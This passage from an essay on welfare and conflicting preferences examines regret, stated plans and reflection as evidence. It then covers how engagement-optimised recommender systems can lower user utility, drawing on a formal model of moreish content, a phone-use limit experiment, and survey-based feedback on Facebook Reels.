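The agent feels regret when the pleasure is over and the harm is present. Her regret still seems relevant, because by then she has experienced both. But if she gives no weight to past pleasure, she will regret even the indulgence with a harm of 5, which she wanted both in advance and on the day. An observer who relied on regret alone would advise against almost every pleasure that causes later harm.

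Stated plans have a similar problem, because people make them before the temptation is close. A person can also state a plan without having to follow it, so she may announce what she thinks she ought to want. Considered judgement, reached with good information and enough time, is more reliable on matters of fact. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left. We can tell without a theory of welfare that these visitors have misjudged their options. But someone who knows what eating dessert involves and still wants it has made no mistake of this kind, and thinking it over may only make the pleasure less vivid to her or sway her towards what her friends approve of.

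Normative assumptions could also be built from people's shared judgements about who is being irrational, as Armstrong and Mindermann suggest. Ericson and Laibson ask whether laws could be similarly informative, since compulsory schooling and state pensions seem partly designed to counter present focus. They think such policies probably reflect both insight and error. They also cite evidence that people predict other people's present focus better than their own.

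Someone who is good at predicting what a person will do may not know what is good for her. An observer who isn't going to eat the dessert is as removed from its pleasure as the diner was when she made her plan. Observers may also share a prejudice about which pleasures are respectable.

Regret, plans, reflection and outside opinion all come from people who are not enjoying the reward at the time, so they may all undervalue it. If all four count against smoking, they are therefore weaker evidence than four independent sources would be. Asking people how much they are enjoying something while it happens would help to check the 10 in the example, but would not show how to weigh the 10 against the 15.

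### When more use means less value

Recommender systems raise this problem on a large scale. They usually learn which posts or videos to show from clicks, viewing time and other signs of engagement. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that these signals mostly reflect fast, emotional reactions, so a system trained on them learns more about what people react to than about what they would want on reflection.

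Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan compare such a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will take the bowl away. Their model assumes the platform wants only to make its users happy, so any harm comes from misreading behaviour, not from pursuing profit.

In the model, a user views items one after another. An impulsive system 1 and a forward-looking system 2 share control of when to stop. Three quantities describe the content:

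- **Value, v,** is the average utility of an item to system 2 while it is still interested. Each item also uses up time worth W elsewhere.
- **Span, q,** is the probability, after each item, that system 2 is still interested.
- **Moreishness, p,** is the probability that an item makes system 1 go straight on to the next one, whatever system 2 wants.

System 2 stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that, the user keeps going for as long as system 1 is hooked, which adds p/(1 − p) items on average, each with a loss of W. For a user who visits the platform,

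expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p),

expected items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

System 2 foresees this and stays away if the expected utility is negative. The table shows the effect of more moreish content when v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8.

| Moreishness, p | Items viewed | Utility to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.909 | 15 | 0 |
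| 0.92 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

A platform trying to maximise viewing would raise p to about 0.909, where the user views three times as many items as at the start and gets no utility from the visit. Any further increase would make its heaviest user suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the platform can change only p. The platform could not detect the problem in advance from session lengths alone. A session of nine items gives a utility of 6 if p is 0.8, but 18 if p is 0 and the session is longer because q has risen to 8/9.

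Moreish content can be good for the user, because content that appeals to system 1 may also be more valuable to system 2. If value v rises with moreishness p, so that v = 3 + p, the user's utility peaks at 11.5 when p is about 0.55. Content can also hold people longer without being moreish, as when a long series of instructional videos replaces one short video that would have been enough. Engagement is a good guide to utility if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value.

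Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to find out what kind of content a platform has. If users say they wanted to view five items but they actually viewed nine, the four extra items mean that p/(1 − p) = 4, so p = 0.8. But the aim should not be to eliminate unwanted viewing, because in the example where v rises with p, the best content still leads to about 1.2 unwanted items per visit, and people who never visit have no unwanted viewing.

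In the model, system 2's preferences count as the user's real ones, which is the long-run view. Someone who instead gave priority to the user's preferences at the moment of choice would not accept that the extra items were a loss.

### What people choose when they can limit themselves

For *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) ran an experiment with about 2,000 American adults to measure how far people's phone use departs from what they want in advance. They recorded the time each person spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Some participants could set daily time limits for each app, and in most cases they could not immediately override these limits.

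Access to the limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. Although nobody paid them to, 78 per cent of the participants with access set limits that restricted their use and kept them into the final weeks. On average, people would give up $4.20 for three more weeks of access. One-off offers of commitment can attract people who are confused, as the gym contracts did, but confusion is less likely to explain limits that people keep for months.

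In a separate treatment, Allcott and colleagues paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. It was still 19 minutes lower in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. This suggests that use is partly a habit. The researchers combined the results in a model and estimated that self-control problems, amplified by habit, account for 48 minutes a day, or 31 per cent of use.

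That estimate is the difference between what people do and what they would choose in advance. A new limit took effect only the next day, so participants had to set their limits in advance. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people's preferences conflict and that they are willing to act on their long-run preference. It cannot show whether that preference is the right one to follow.

Some other results bear on that more directly. People in both treatments reported fewer signs of addiction, such as losing sleep or using the phone mindlessly. The payments also improved an overall index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people could concentrate better. The effects on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression were not statistically significant.

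*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, estimates that self-control problems cost each user $4.62 every three weeks, or about $20 billion a year for all American users. It compares this with estimates that individual platforms provide from $50 billion to more than $300 billion of value a year. People can use something more than they would like and still be much better off for having it.

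Participants also varied widely around the averages. About 42 per cent did not want to change their phone use, while about 40 per cent wanted to cut it by at least a fifth. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. A platform that assumed everyone had the average bias would wrongly restrict many people and do too little for others.

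The participants volunteered through online advertisements in 2020, early in the pandemic, and the surveys guided them towards limits that matched their stated ideals. Allcott and colleagues expect limits offered without this guidance would have had less effect. Short videos have since become far more popular, so self-control problems may be different now.

### Separating utility from engagement

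Users can try to correct a recommender system by changing how they behave. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) studies someone who wants calm music while working but listens for longer when the platform plays something livelier. Suppose she listens to ten tracks in a lively session and four in a calm one. If she always accepts what the platform offers, it learns to play lively music. To make calm music the better choice for a platform that maximises listening, she has to turn down lively sessions more than 60 per cent of the time, because accepting 40 per cent of them would average four tracks (0.4 × 10), the same as a calm session. She therefore has to give up sessions now to get better recommendations later, which is hard for someone who has trouble resisting lively music.

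Platforms can also ask users what they think. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a system that learns from surveys as well as from likes and viewing time. According to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026), the survey appears between videos with the question "How well does this video match your interests?" Social Media Today reports that, by Meta's figures, the match between recommendations and users' interests rose from 48.3 per cent to more than 70 per cent.

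This probably corrects some errors, such as treating a video as interesting because someone watched it in disbelief. But people answer the question in the middle of a session, and a video can match their interests and still keep them on the platform longer than they wanted. Asking whether the session was a good use of their time would be closer to the long-run view.

Meta also reports that engagement and retention went up, but neither is clear evidence that users are better off. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) points out that people may return to a platform out of habit, compulsion or a lack of alternatives. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, returning is better evidence than staying because system 2 decides whether to visit, but this no longer holds if opening the app has become a habit.

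*You Know What You Will Like* (2026) finds that users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, predicted their own ratings of films they had not yet seen better than recommender systems did. Asking people directly can therefore add information that their past behaviour lacks. But ratings are imperfect too, because the same person may rate a film differently on different occasions, and people's ratings move towards any predicted rating that the site displays.

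A forecast and a later rating are also both reflective judgements. Someone may correctly predict that she will rate a documentary highly and still choose a comedy every evening. Even with data on both her ratings and her viewing, the platform's designers still have to decide how much of each genre to recommend.
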